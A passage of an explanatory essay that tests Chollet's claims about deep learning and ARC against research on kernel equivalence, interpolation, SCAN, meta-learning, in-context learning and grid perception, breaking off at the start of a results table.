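The numbered argument supports the middle reading, because its conclusion covers only static inference. ARC Prize has held much the same position since December 2024. The strong reading matches what Knoop and Chollet said in October 2024 if we take "all deep learning" literally, although they were already recommending that researchers combine networks with program search.

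A fair test of the strong reading requires the network itself to solve the puzzles. When Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write programs, the weights stayed frozen, but ordinary software picked the programs that fitted, so a defender of the strong reading could credit that software. A single chain of thought is a better test because the network produces every step. Before ARC Prize tested o3, OpenAI had trained that version on 75% of the public training puzzles. That training makes it harder to say how much of its score came from adaptation, even though it doesn't make the hidden rules familiar.

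The middle reading is harder to test, partly because a forward pass goes through many layers. A network could mirror the toy grid in its early layers and recolour it in later ones without producing any written steps. If defenders of the middle reading count this as "reasoning inside the network", no direct answer could refute them. The reading can be tested only if "searching" and "reasoning" refer to things an outsider can check, such as written steps, several candidate answers or a change in the weights.

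The test puzzles must also combine operations in ways the network did not see in training. If a developer trained a network on millions of artificial puzzles, and some combined mirroring with recolouring, the network could solve the toy puzzle by fetching. It would be better to train it on each operation separately and on other pairs of operations, and hold back this pair until the test. Barrett and colleagues did something similar with pairs of rules, and their network WReN scored well above chance on the held-back pairs, though far below its score on familiar ones. WReN answered directly, with frozen weights, so this is evidence against the claim that static inference can do no recombination. The claim that it does too little to solve most ARC puzzles is easier to defend, but that is a claim about degree, and larger networks might do better.

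The weak reading describes only the past, and the scores from those years support it. It doesn't identify a cause or imply anything about later models, so it would still be true if a much larger network later solved every puzzle in a single pass.

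## Do trained networks only relate new inputs to training examples?

Chollet's second premise is that a trained network works only in situations that resemble its training situations. This is hard to test without a definition of resemblance. He is most explicit about it in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, whose third edition came out in 2025. He warns readers never to expect a deep learning model to do "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples". Interpolation means filling in between known points, such as estimating the noon temperature from readings at eleven and one.

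Chollet means interpolation along a manifold, not between raw inputs. A manifold here is a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256^784 forms, and the tiny fraction that look like handwritten digits lie on such a surface. Moving along it gradually turns one digit into another, whereas averaging two digits pixel by pixel usually gives something that isn't a digit. On Chollet's account, the network learns an approximation of this surface during training, then interprets a new digit through its neighbours there.

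### A network as a sum over its training examples

A theorem by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos seems to prove the premise. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that a trained network is close to an older kind of learning system, one that stores its training examples and compares each new input with all of them. The output of such a system has the form

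y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here x is the new input, y(x) is the output, and xᵢ is the i-th training example. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar x is to xᵢ. The coefficient aᵢ sets how strongly xᵢ affects the output, and b is the network's output for x before training.

The derivation follows a single step of gradient descent, which changes each weight wⱼ by −η · ∂L/∂wⱼ, as before. The loss L depends on the weights only through the network's outputs yᵢ on the training examples, so the chain rule of calculus splits the change into one part per example. Changing the weights also shifts the output at any other input x, by

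Δy(x) = −η · Σᵢ (∂L/∂yᵢ) · k(x, xᵢ)

where k(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂y(x)/∂wⱼ) · (∂y(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ)

The quantity k is large when the same small changes to the weights would push both outputs the same way. If the steps are infinitely small, adding them up over training gives the formula above. K is the total of k along the path the weights took, and aᵢ is minus the average of ∂L/∂yᵢ along that path, weighted by k.

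Domingos concluded that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples". He thought this explained why networks become unreliable as inputs move away from the nearest training example. He also doubted the common view that deep learning discovers new ways of representing data.

### Does the formula limit what a network can do?

An ordinary kernel machine's coefficients are fixed once training ends, but in Domingos's formula aᵢ and b both depend on x, as he points out, so the importance of each training example can change with each new input. That weakens the result a lot, because nearly any function fits a formula whose coefficients are free to vary with the input.

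Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) partly repaired this in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, with a version of the formula for classifiers that is exact, has fixed coefficients, and works with training steps of ordinary size. They also found that Domingos's formula, which assumes infinitely small steps, has significant errors when the steps are of ordinary size. So a trained network can be a kernel machine in the strict sense, at least if it is a classifier.

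That matters less because the kernel compares gradients, which training shapes, rather than measuring similarity in the everyday sense. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close together by this measure, however far apart they are along the axis. Two ARC grids that share no coloured cells could likewise count as similar if the network processes them with the same weights.

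The formula also doesn't limit how far a network can generalize. For example, suppose the model y = w·x, whose single weight starts at zero, is trained on one example, x₁ = 1 with the answer 2, using a step size of ½ and half the squared error as the loss. For this model, k(x, x₁) is x times x₁, so at x = 1,000 it equals 1,000. The first error is 2, so the first step adds ½ × 2 × 1,000 = 1,000 to the output at x = 1,000. The error halves with each step, so later steps add 500, 250, 125 and so on. The total approaches 2,000, which is correct if the rule is y = 2x, even though the formula only relates x to one training example a thousand times smaller.

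The theorem also applies to the wavy curve from the earlier comparison, so it can't explain why one model extrapolates and the other doesn't.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found both outcomes in experiments on filling in shapes. The network receives an outline and has to mark every pixel inside it. A simple method that works for any outline is to move along each row, counting the outline pixels so far, and mark a pixel as inside if the count is odd. For a task with a single row of 128 pixels, they designed a network that could carry out this method exactly with the right weights. Training found those weights when the network was wide enough. After training on rows with ten outline pixels, the network's error on rows with twenty was about one in ten million.

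This success depended on the network's exact design. Training no longer found the exact method when one of the filters was slightly larger. When the network had more layers, it learned a rougher method whose error grew from about 0.001 on rows with ten outline pixels to 0.01 on rows with twenty. A standard image network was also trained on 10,000 two-dimensional shapes. Its output had a 99.8% overlap with the right answer on similar shapes, but only 51% on a much more intricate one.

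Courtois and colleagues side with Domingos and conclude that networks learn only by similarity, with no guarantee of extrapolating. Their experiments support the claim that extrapolation isn't guaranteed. But the network that went from ten outline pixels to twenty had learned a rule that works well beyond its training data, so networks can sometimes extrapolate.

The theorem is even less informative about language models on ARC. In that case, the input x is the whole prompt, including the demonstrations, so a sum of comparisons with training texts might still amount to a procedure for working out a new rule.

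### Inside or outside the training data

Another way to make "resemble" precise is to ask whether new inputs fall between the training examples. If you stretch a rubber band around pins on a board, the area inside is the pins' convex hull. In any number of dimensions, the hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages with no negative weights. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls it interpolation when a new point lies in the hull and extrapolation when it doesn't. The paper argues that networks almost never interpolate by this definition.

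The reason is geometric. A point is outside the hull if there is even one direction in which it lies further out than every training point, and each added dimension creates more directions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points N exceeds

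2^(d/2) / d

That comes to about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50, and 11 trillion for 100. A 28-by-28 image has 784 dimensions, one per pixel, which would require about 10^115 points. Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how quickly the number of points needed grows with dimension.

Chollet's account concerns the network's learned space more than the pixels, and Balestriero and colleagues tested that too. They took an image-recognition network that had trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. The network represents each image internally as 512 numbers. The researchers picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

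| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even with only 30 of the 512 numbers, almost all the photographs were outside the hull. Networks classify such photographs very well, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will generalize. If premise 2 means that networks succeed only inside the hull, it is false.

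But an input can lie outside the hull and still be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than random points do. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that Balestriero and colleagues looked for interpolation in the wrong space. For example, if two neurons respond most strongly to different positions on a line, their pair of responses traces a curve as the position moves from one training point to another. Every position on the way is between the two training points, but the matching responses lie off the straight segment that joins the two training responses, and so outside their hull.

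To find the underlying "line" in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses data into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. He applied it to the last hidden layer of several image classifiers, which represents each image as 128 numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to reconstruct the layer with almost no loss in the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images did lie inside the hull.

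Balestriero and colleagues had already shown a reason for caution about such methods, which is that compression can create interpolation that wasn't there before. They used eight popular techniques to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but after the reduction many appeared to be surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check is a decent answer to this concern because it shows that the compressed space keeps what the classifier needs, though it doesn't show that the classifier itself works by interpolating there.

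His other finding is better evidence for Chollet. Closeness to training images in the learned space predicted accuracy on test images, more strongly in better networks, while lying inside the hull predicted little. Unlike a definition, the claim that closeness predicts accuracy can be tested. It also fits Chollet's idea of local generalization, in which accuracy falls gradually with distance rather than dropping sharply at a boundary.

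However, all of this concerns new examples of a known task. Also, if researchers look for the learned space only after training, they could describe almost any success as interpolation within it. It would be better to decide in advance what will be new about the test questions.

### New combinations of known words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built such a test, called SCAN, from an artificial language with only 13 words and six actions. Its 20,910 commands translate into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Anyone who knows how each word works can translate every command. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual choice for machine translation.

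The networks did extremely well when the researchers split the commands at random. Trained on 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Trained on only 4%, or about 840 commands, it still translated about 93% correctly. The networks could therefore handle new commands that combined familiar parts.

The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one experiment, the training commands needed at most 22 actions, and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early caused only some of the errors.

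In the most famous experiment, the training set included "jump" only on its own, alongside every kind of command for verbs such as "walk" and "run". The networks then had to translate commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left" into actions. The best one got 1.2% right. When the researchers held back "turn left" in the same way, the best result was 90.3%. The difference seems to arise because commands such as "walk left" also produce a left turn, so the networks saw that action in many contexts during training, whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump".

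As with Marcus's copying network and the final 1, people easily see the parallel between the missing case and the familiar ones, but nothing in the training taught the network to use it. Lake and Baroni found that the network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while its representation of "jump" was not especially close to any other.

Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which could make the test unfair. They therefore added a few combined commands with "jump" to the training set. With eight of these in the training set, accuracy on the others was 38.3%, and it rose to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The network learned the pattern gradually from examples, while a person would probably need one or none. Even when it did well, it made strange mistakes, such as translating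 "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failing on "jump right and turn left".

Other researchers disputed how much SCAN shows. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that it doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which Lake and Baroni criticized their first design and used new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The follow-up found considerably more systematic behaviour but reached the same overall conclusion. Convolutional networks, a design more common in image recognition, did better than recurrent ones but still made errors with no clear pattern.

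### Training on tasks that keep changing

Six years later, the same two researchers got a network to pass most of these tests. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only about 1.4 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated language, whereas ordinary training repeats one fixed task many times. In each task, the network received a few example translations as part of its input and had to translate new phrases in the same language. Memorising word meanings didn't help, because they changed from task to task. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning for compositionality.

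They then gave the network and 25 people the same test, in a language that was not in the network's training tasks. Some of its words stand for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red and "lug" for blue. Others are instructions. "Fep" makes the previous circle appear three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. After seeing 14 examples, the people and the network had to translate ten new phrases, some of which combined several instructions.

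People got 80.7% right and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, the scores were 72.5% and 77.8%. The scores are close partly by design, because the training answers included typical human mistakes about as often as people make them. It is more telling that the network from the most systematic of ten training runs got every phrase right when it gave its most likely answer instead of sampling at random from its likely ones. Its weights didn't change during the test, and it produced no written reasoning.

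Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN. This time they kept swapping the meanings of words during training, so that the network had to work out what "jump" meant from the examples in front of it. Here are the results, with those of the earlier recurrent networks:

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, changing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commands of familiar kinds | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
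| "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| New combinations with "around right" | no figure | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| New combinations with "opposite right" | no figure | 0% | 99.9% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | no figure | 0% |

The transformer was no better than the recurrent networks at "jump" after ordinary training, so its design doesn't explain the improvement. But the swaps used some knowledge of which words are of the same type, which gave the network a strong hint that "jump" behaves like "walk". The networks in the first experiment didn't get that hint.

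The network failed on all the longer sequences, as the bottom row shows. It also failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a similar test that uses English sentences. Swapping words had given it no practice with either. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task is like the training tasks, even if the questions within that task are unlike its examples. It does not prepare a standard network for tasks of a different kind. Their preliminary tests of GPT-4 suggested that large language models had not clearly solved the problem either.

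So premise 2 holds if it is about resemblance between tasks, but that makes it much weaker than Chollet's argument needs. The circle language was new to the network, yet the network combined "dax", "kiki" and "lug" correctly after its weights had stopped changing. Premise 4, that static inference does no recombination, is therefore false in general, unless learning from examples in a prompt counts as test-time adaptation. It could still be true of the networks that failed on ARC, whose training may not have included enough tasks like ARC puzzles.

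The range of new tasks a network can handle would then depend on its training, and later research has moved toward that view. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) attributes this kind of generalization to diversity, as its title indicates, while *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, a 2025 conference paper cited in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), attributes it to scale. If either is right, the special training tasks of 2023 are not the only way to get a network to recombine what it has learned.

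Inputs longer than those seen in training are still difficult in both theory and practice. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) studies models that combine the output scores of several component models. Under certain conditions, the combined model can do the combined task at a given length if each component can already do its own part at that length. The theory doesn't establish that trained transformers in general can handle inputs longer than those they trained on. The paper cites a 2024 conjecture that a transformer can do so when the task has a simple enough solution in RASP, a programming language that mimics a transformer's operations.

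## Does learning from examples in the prompt count as adaptation?

In-context learning means a network picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Its weights stay the same, but its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes on, depend on everything in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights as storing a general procedure and the activations as storing what the network has extracted about the current task. On this view, the examples act as temporary training data.

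If in-context learning can solve new tasks, it undermines Chollet's argument whether or not it counts as adaptation. If it counts, static inference can adapt, and premise 4 is false. If it doesn't, frozen networks can solve new tasks without adapting. A defender of the argument would have to say that the tasks are not really new. So it matters what a network computes from the examples, and how far the new task can be from those it trained on.

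### A frozen layer that does a step of gradient descent

Transformers move information around a prompt through attention. For each item in the prompt, an attention layer scores every item for relevance to it, multiplies a value taken from each item by its score, and adds up the results. Before the multiplication, standard transformers pass the scores through softmax, a function that makes them add up to one. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) left out softmax, which gives "linear" attention. They found weights that make one linear attention layer reproduce one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples.

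Suppose the prompt has N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a rule y = W·x, followed by a new input x. A separate one-weight model that starts at W = 0 and takes one step to reduce half its mean squared error would end up with

W = (η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and would predict W·x. In the attention layer, the score between example i and the new input is xᵢ·x, and the value taken from the example is yᵢ. (The original construction has a minus sign that a later step reverses.) The layer's fixed weights multiply the total by η/N, so its output is

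(η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

This is the same number. Here is what the layer does with two examples, a step size of 0.4 and the new input x = 3:

| Examples in the prompt | Rule | Layer's output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | y = 2x | 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6 | 6 |
| (1, −3) and (2, −6) | y = −3x | 0.2 × (−3×3 − 6×6) = −9 | −9 |
| (2, 4) and (4, 8) | y = 2x | 0.2 × (4×6 + 8×12) = 24 | 6 |
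| (1, 1) and (2, 4) | y = x² | 0.2 × (1×3 + 4×6) = 5.4 | 9 |

In the first two rows, the same frozen weights apply two different rules, though they store neither 2 nor −3. The third row fails because the step size is also frozen and is too big for these larger inputs. The fourth fails because the layer can only fit straight lines through zero. One step of ordinary gradient descent on the one-weight model would make exactly the same mistakes.

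Training produces this solution without anyone setting the weights by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on randomly generated regression tasks, and its weights matched their construction after a correction for scale. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer still behaved like gradient descent, and both did worse. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for this kind of layer and data, the best possible weights carry out one step of gradient descent. Trained networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and closely matched a variant that also adjusts the inputs.

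With softmax restored, a layer with one set of attention scores could not match gradient descent, but a layer with two came much closer. Von Oswald and colleagues worked with small transformers and simple regression problems, and they expect their account to explain only part of in-context learning. Their results still show that changing activations can have the same effect as changing weights. ARC Prize counts a few steps of gradient descent on a puzzle's demonstrations as adaptation, so it would be odd not to say that a layer adapts when it gives the same answer as one such step.

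### How many training tasks does it take?

The networks in those experiments got a new regression task at every training step. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the number of training tasks is limited. Each task is a list of eight coefficients, w. The prompt gives up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a slightly noisy output, and the network has to predict the next output.

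They compared the network with two ideal methods. The first assumes that the task must be one of the training tasks, and takes a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σₜ pₜwₜ, with pₜ proportional to exp(−Eₜ / 2σ²)

Here Eₜ is the total squared error that training task t makes on the prompt's examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second method, ridge regression, ignores the list of training tasks and fits the coefficients directly to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero:

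ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the only training tasks were y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt contains examples of y = 5x. As the number of examples grows, the first method's predictions approach 3x, while the second's approach 5x.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising method, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it became more like ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training examples per task moved the network towards the memorising method, while above it they moved the network towards ridge regression. Above the threshold, the network also solved unseen tasks about as well as any method could, including tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising method did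 poorly.

The network did this even though memorising would have given it a lower training loss. The training tasks also came nowhere near covering every possible task. When Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of coefficients, the threshold only roughly doubled, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer an explanation in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied kernel machines, the systems from Domingos's theorem, which compare each new input (here, a whole prompt) with stored training examples. As the training data grew, the kernel machines first learned the average training task, then a general solution close to ridge regression, and only later the details that identify individual training tasks. The general solution is therefore a rough, early version of the memorising one.

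This is a problem for Chollet's second premise, that a network only works near its training data. A kernel machine only relates new prompts to old ones, yet it can solve regression tasks it has never seen.

Turnbull and Simon also think that the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. After training on only four tasks, chosen to be evenly spread, a simple network solved new three-coefficient tasks almost perfectly. They kept a transformer from memorising its 256 training tasks by choosing tasks without one of the statistical irregularities that random samples have. Their theory predicts that a kernel machine will eventually memorise its tasks if trained long enough. Raventós and colleagues saw no return to memorising above their threshold, even after four times as much training, and doubted that undertraining fully explained this. Neither experiment can show what would happen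 with unlimited training.

The training tasks don't have to surround the new ones either. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks covered only part of the space of possible directions. Once the angle they covered reached about 120 degrees, networks could also handle tasks 175 degrees from the centre of the training range.

### When the new task belongs to another family

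All these new tasks were still linear regressions. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on several families of functions, then tested them on functions outside those families.

The networks did extremely well on the families of functions they were trained on. One network was trained on linear functions with 20 non-zero coefficients and linear functions with only two. Given 16 examples of either kind, it predicted about as well as a network that specialised in that kind, so it was evidently identifying which family the examples came from.

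Another network was trained on straight lines and cosine waves. It could continue either one from a few examples, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of the two. It did reasonably well only when the line or the wave dominated, making the sum nearly identical to a function of the kind it was trained on. The network could also continue waves with frequencies that were uncommon in training, but it failed at frequencies so extreme that only about 100 of its billion training examples lay in that range.

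Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning depends more on what the training data covers than on any broad ability to generalize. This is compatible with what Raventós and colleagues found, because a network can learn to fit any coefficients in a linear formula and still be unable to fit another kind of formula. The attention layer, for example, could fit y = −3x but not y = x².

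The networks took numbers directly as inputs, and an attempt to train a version that reads them as text-like tokens failed. So it is unclear how much we can infer from the breakdown about language models, whose training data includes many more kinds of task.

### Selecting a procedure or composing a new one

Chollet's side can accept all of this. On the "memorize, fetch, apply" account, the network has stored one procedure for fitting lines and another for fitting waves, and the examples determine which one it fetches and what numbers it puts in, so it has composed nothing new. The other side replies that a frozen network worked out a rule it had never seen from new examples, and that this is what adapting to a task means.

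A common theory of in-context learning supports the first view. It treats the network as a Bayesian reasoner that weighs up the tasks in its training data:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

If a task never occurs in training, P(task) is zero, and no number of examples in the prompt can raise it. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, accept this but point out that a model can still carry out an unfamiliar task as a series of familiar steps, each of which it can identify from examples. The errors from the steps add up, however. Their theory also assumes that somebody supplies the right steps, but finding them is much of the difficulty in an ARC puzzle.

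The Bayesian argument describes an ideal predictor for the training data, and real networks can differ from it. In the regression experiments, every test task had a prior probability of zero, but above the threshold the network still solved them. So the network was not selecting among its training tasks, though it may have been selecting among broader procedures, such as line-fitting.

Experiments with language models offer some support for selection. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that examples with wrong labels can still improve a model's performance. If the model were learning the mapping from the examples alone, wrong labels should lead it to wrong answers, so the examples were probably helping it identify a task it had already learned in training. The review also cites tests with substitution ciphers and regression, and concludes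 that models can combine what they learned in training with what they learn from the prompt.

Other results fit both accounts. Tong and colleagues give the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", where the rule could be the capital or the largest city. They tested the open model Qwen3-235B on a similar task, matching countries with sports, and it scored 20% with eight ambiguous examples and 60% with eight that pointed clearly to one rule. Clear examples should help a model whether it is selecting a rule or learning one.

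The strong reading, that no network with fixed weights can solve a new task, is false if linear regression with new coefficients counts as a new task, or if Lake and Baroni's circle language was a new task for their frozen network. Defending it requires treating all linear regression problems as one task and all small artificial languages as another. But then all ARC puzzles could equally count as one task, and ARC would no longer test what Chollet designed it to test.

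### An experiment to tell them apart

A test can distinguish the two accounts by leaving one combination of familiar operations out of training, as Barrett and colleagues did with pairs of rules. The network then sees examples of that combination only in its prompt and has to answer directly. It should get the combination right if it can compose operations, but if it can only select a known procedure, its answer should follow whichever one fits best.

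The held-back combination has to compute a different function from the combinations used in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* warns that different sequences of operations can compute the same function, which encourages networks to learn shortcuts. In the toy puzzle, for example, "recolour, then mirror" gives the same result as "mirror, then recolour", so a network trained on the first would already have learned the second.

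Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran nearly this experiment. They trained one small transformer on five families of waves, namely sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x, each multiplied by a random number. A second transformer trained on the first four families and on a single type of combination, weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x. Both received the same amount of training. Here are their average squared errors when the prompt held at least 30 examples:

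| Function behind the examples | Trained on single waves only | Also trained on sin x with sin 2x | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four shared single waves | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| Sum of sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| Sum of cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.101 |
| Sum of all four | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

The first network could fit each component function almost perfectly but couldn't fit their sum, even with dozens of examples of the sum in the prompt, as the selection account predicts. The second network was trained on one sum of two waves and could then fit sums that weren't in its training data, including a sum of four waves.

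Multiplication was harder. The network trained only on single waves did no better than guessing on the product of all four waves, with an error of 0.051. Training on one product of two waves reduced the error to 0.010, and training on four different products reduced it to 0.007. Applying one function to the output of another, the closest of the three operations to a multi-step ARC rule, was harder still.

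A defender of the selection account could say that the second network acquired one more procedure, "fit a weighted sum", and selected it. That is probably right, but a procedure that can combine anything the network has learned is a way of composing, so the two sides would be describing the same ability in different words. Either way, the network didn't have this ability until its training included an example of combining.

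Two other experiments suggest that networks don't always need that example. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), Lee, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that presented the subtasks of a double exponential calculation. The transformers could then do unseen combined tasks without an example of the combination. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested world models, which are networks that predict how a simulated environment will respond to an action. One model was trained only on environments with a single mechanism each, then tested on environments that combined two. With its weights frozen, it predicted unseen pairs with 31.6% accuracy when the prompt contained no observations and 69.3% when it contained 256. The model lost most or all of this gain when the researchers mismatched the observed actions and outcomes, so it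 was using the content of the observations.

In the same study, the model could combine known mechanisms but did not reliably learn one unlike any in training, a gate that blocks sideways movement in certain rows. With more observations, its overall accuracy rose, but it got worse at the cases where the gate should have stopped something. It often predicted movement straight through the gate.

Even when a task combines familiar operations, success depends on which operations they are. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network that repeats its internal computation several times without writing out intermediate steps. It solved all 72 small grid tasks whose rule was to rotate a shape and move it to a marked position, but 47 of 72 when the rule used reflection instead of rotation.

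These results add to the evidence against premise 4. At least in small artificial domains, they also count against the middle reading, which says that frozen networks need written reasoning or search to solve new tasks. The results are still compatible with the weaker claim that a network composes directly only where its training has prepared it to, and has particular trouble with ingredients that were absent from its training. Since ARC is meant to use familiar ingredients, the amount and variety of training in combining them should matter a great deal there.

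### Large language models

This experiment is difficult to repeat on a large language model because researchers rarely know which combinations were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues came closest by taking LLaMA-3, an open model that Meta had trained on an enormous amount of text, and training it further on function-fitting. Like the small transformer, it failed on nested functions when this extra training included none and generalized to unseen ones when it included a few. So training on all that text had not given it a general ability to combine whatever it learned next, although the narrow extra training may have suppressed some of its earlier abilities.

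*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used made-up symbols instead. An asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words", so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each skill alone and of both together. Across 12 open models, extra examples of the combination raised accuracy, but extra examples of the single skills generally lowered it. Accuracy for Llama-13B, one of the older models, fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill went from 2 to 30.

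The models' mistakes explain why. They often carried out only one of the two skills, and they were more likely to choose a skill when the prompt contained more examples of it. They seemed to match the question to the most similar examples, judging similarity largely by the symbols. Adding intermediate steps to the examples didn't reliably help, because the models could match a skill to the wrong step. This is good evidence for selection, but most of the models came from 2023 and 2024.

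In early 2026, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* found that open models could encode a new pattern from the prompt in their activations and still fail to use it in a simple task. The best commercial reasoning models of the time couldn't use such patterns reliably either, so written reasoning had not solved the problem.

*CL-bench* (2026) tested something closer to ordinary work, with 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge given only in the prompt. The best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. That is enough to show that the model could learn from its prompt, although it failed most of the tasks. As of December 2026, GPT-5.1 is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current models' abilities.

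## Could perception, data or too little computation explain the failures instead?

A network can fail an ARC puzzle for reasons that have little to do with adaptation. It may misread the grids or have trained on too few puzzles, or one pass through its layers may not provide enough computation to solve the puzzle. Each explanation predicts some results that Chollet's argument does not, so experiments can partly distinguish these explanations from his.

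### Reading a picture as a line of digits

People see an ARC grid as a picture, while a language model usually gets it as a string of digits, row by row. In a grid 30 cells wide, horizontal neighbours are adjacent in the string, but vertical neighbours are at least 30 digits apart, so the digits of a vertical line are spread out. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC puzzles in this format, and that the order of the digits affected how well it picked out objects. Cole and Osman cite a score of 23 out of 50 for GPT-4 when researchers described the grids in terms of objects.

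If models fail because they misread the grids, their accuracy should fall as grids get bigger, even when the rule is no harder. Chollet's argument doesn't predict this, because a grid's size doesn't affect whether its rule is new. Shortly after OpenAI announced o3, the blogger anokas sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstrations (*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*). Earlier models had trouble once that number passed about 512, and most puzzles have around 1,000. People's accuracy, taken from the H-ARC study, did not depend on size.

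Puzzles with bigger grids might have rules that are harder for machines, so anokas also enlarged puzzles by doubling every row and column, which quadruples the number of cells but leaves the rule much the same. o1-mini had solved 39 of these puzzles at normal size, but it solved only 8 of them when they were enlarged. Luck explains a little of the drop, since o1-mini had failed on 18 of 57 puzzles that it had solved in an earlier test, but luck can't explain a drop this large.

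The model may still have read the enlarged grids correctly and made mistakes only in writing its answers, since a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. A model with a 99.5% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, will produce a perfect 10-by-10 grid 61% of the time but a perfect 20-by-20 grid only 13% of the time, even if it understands the rule equally well in both cases. anokas noticed that o3 sometimes seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or got the grid's size wrong. Such slips are mistakes in writing the answer more than in perceiving the question, and they aren't failures to adapt.

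### Describing the grids before looking for the rule

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning in models that take images. A model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so its descriptions could not reveal the rule. It then had to solve the puzzle using all the images and descriptions together.

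| Test | Model solving the puzzle | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
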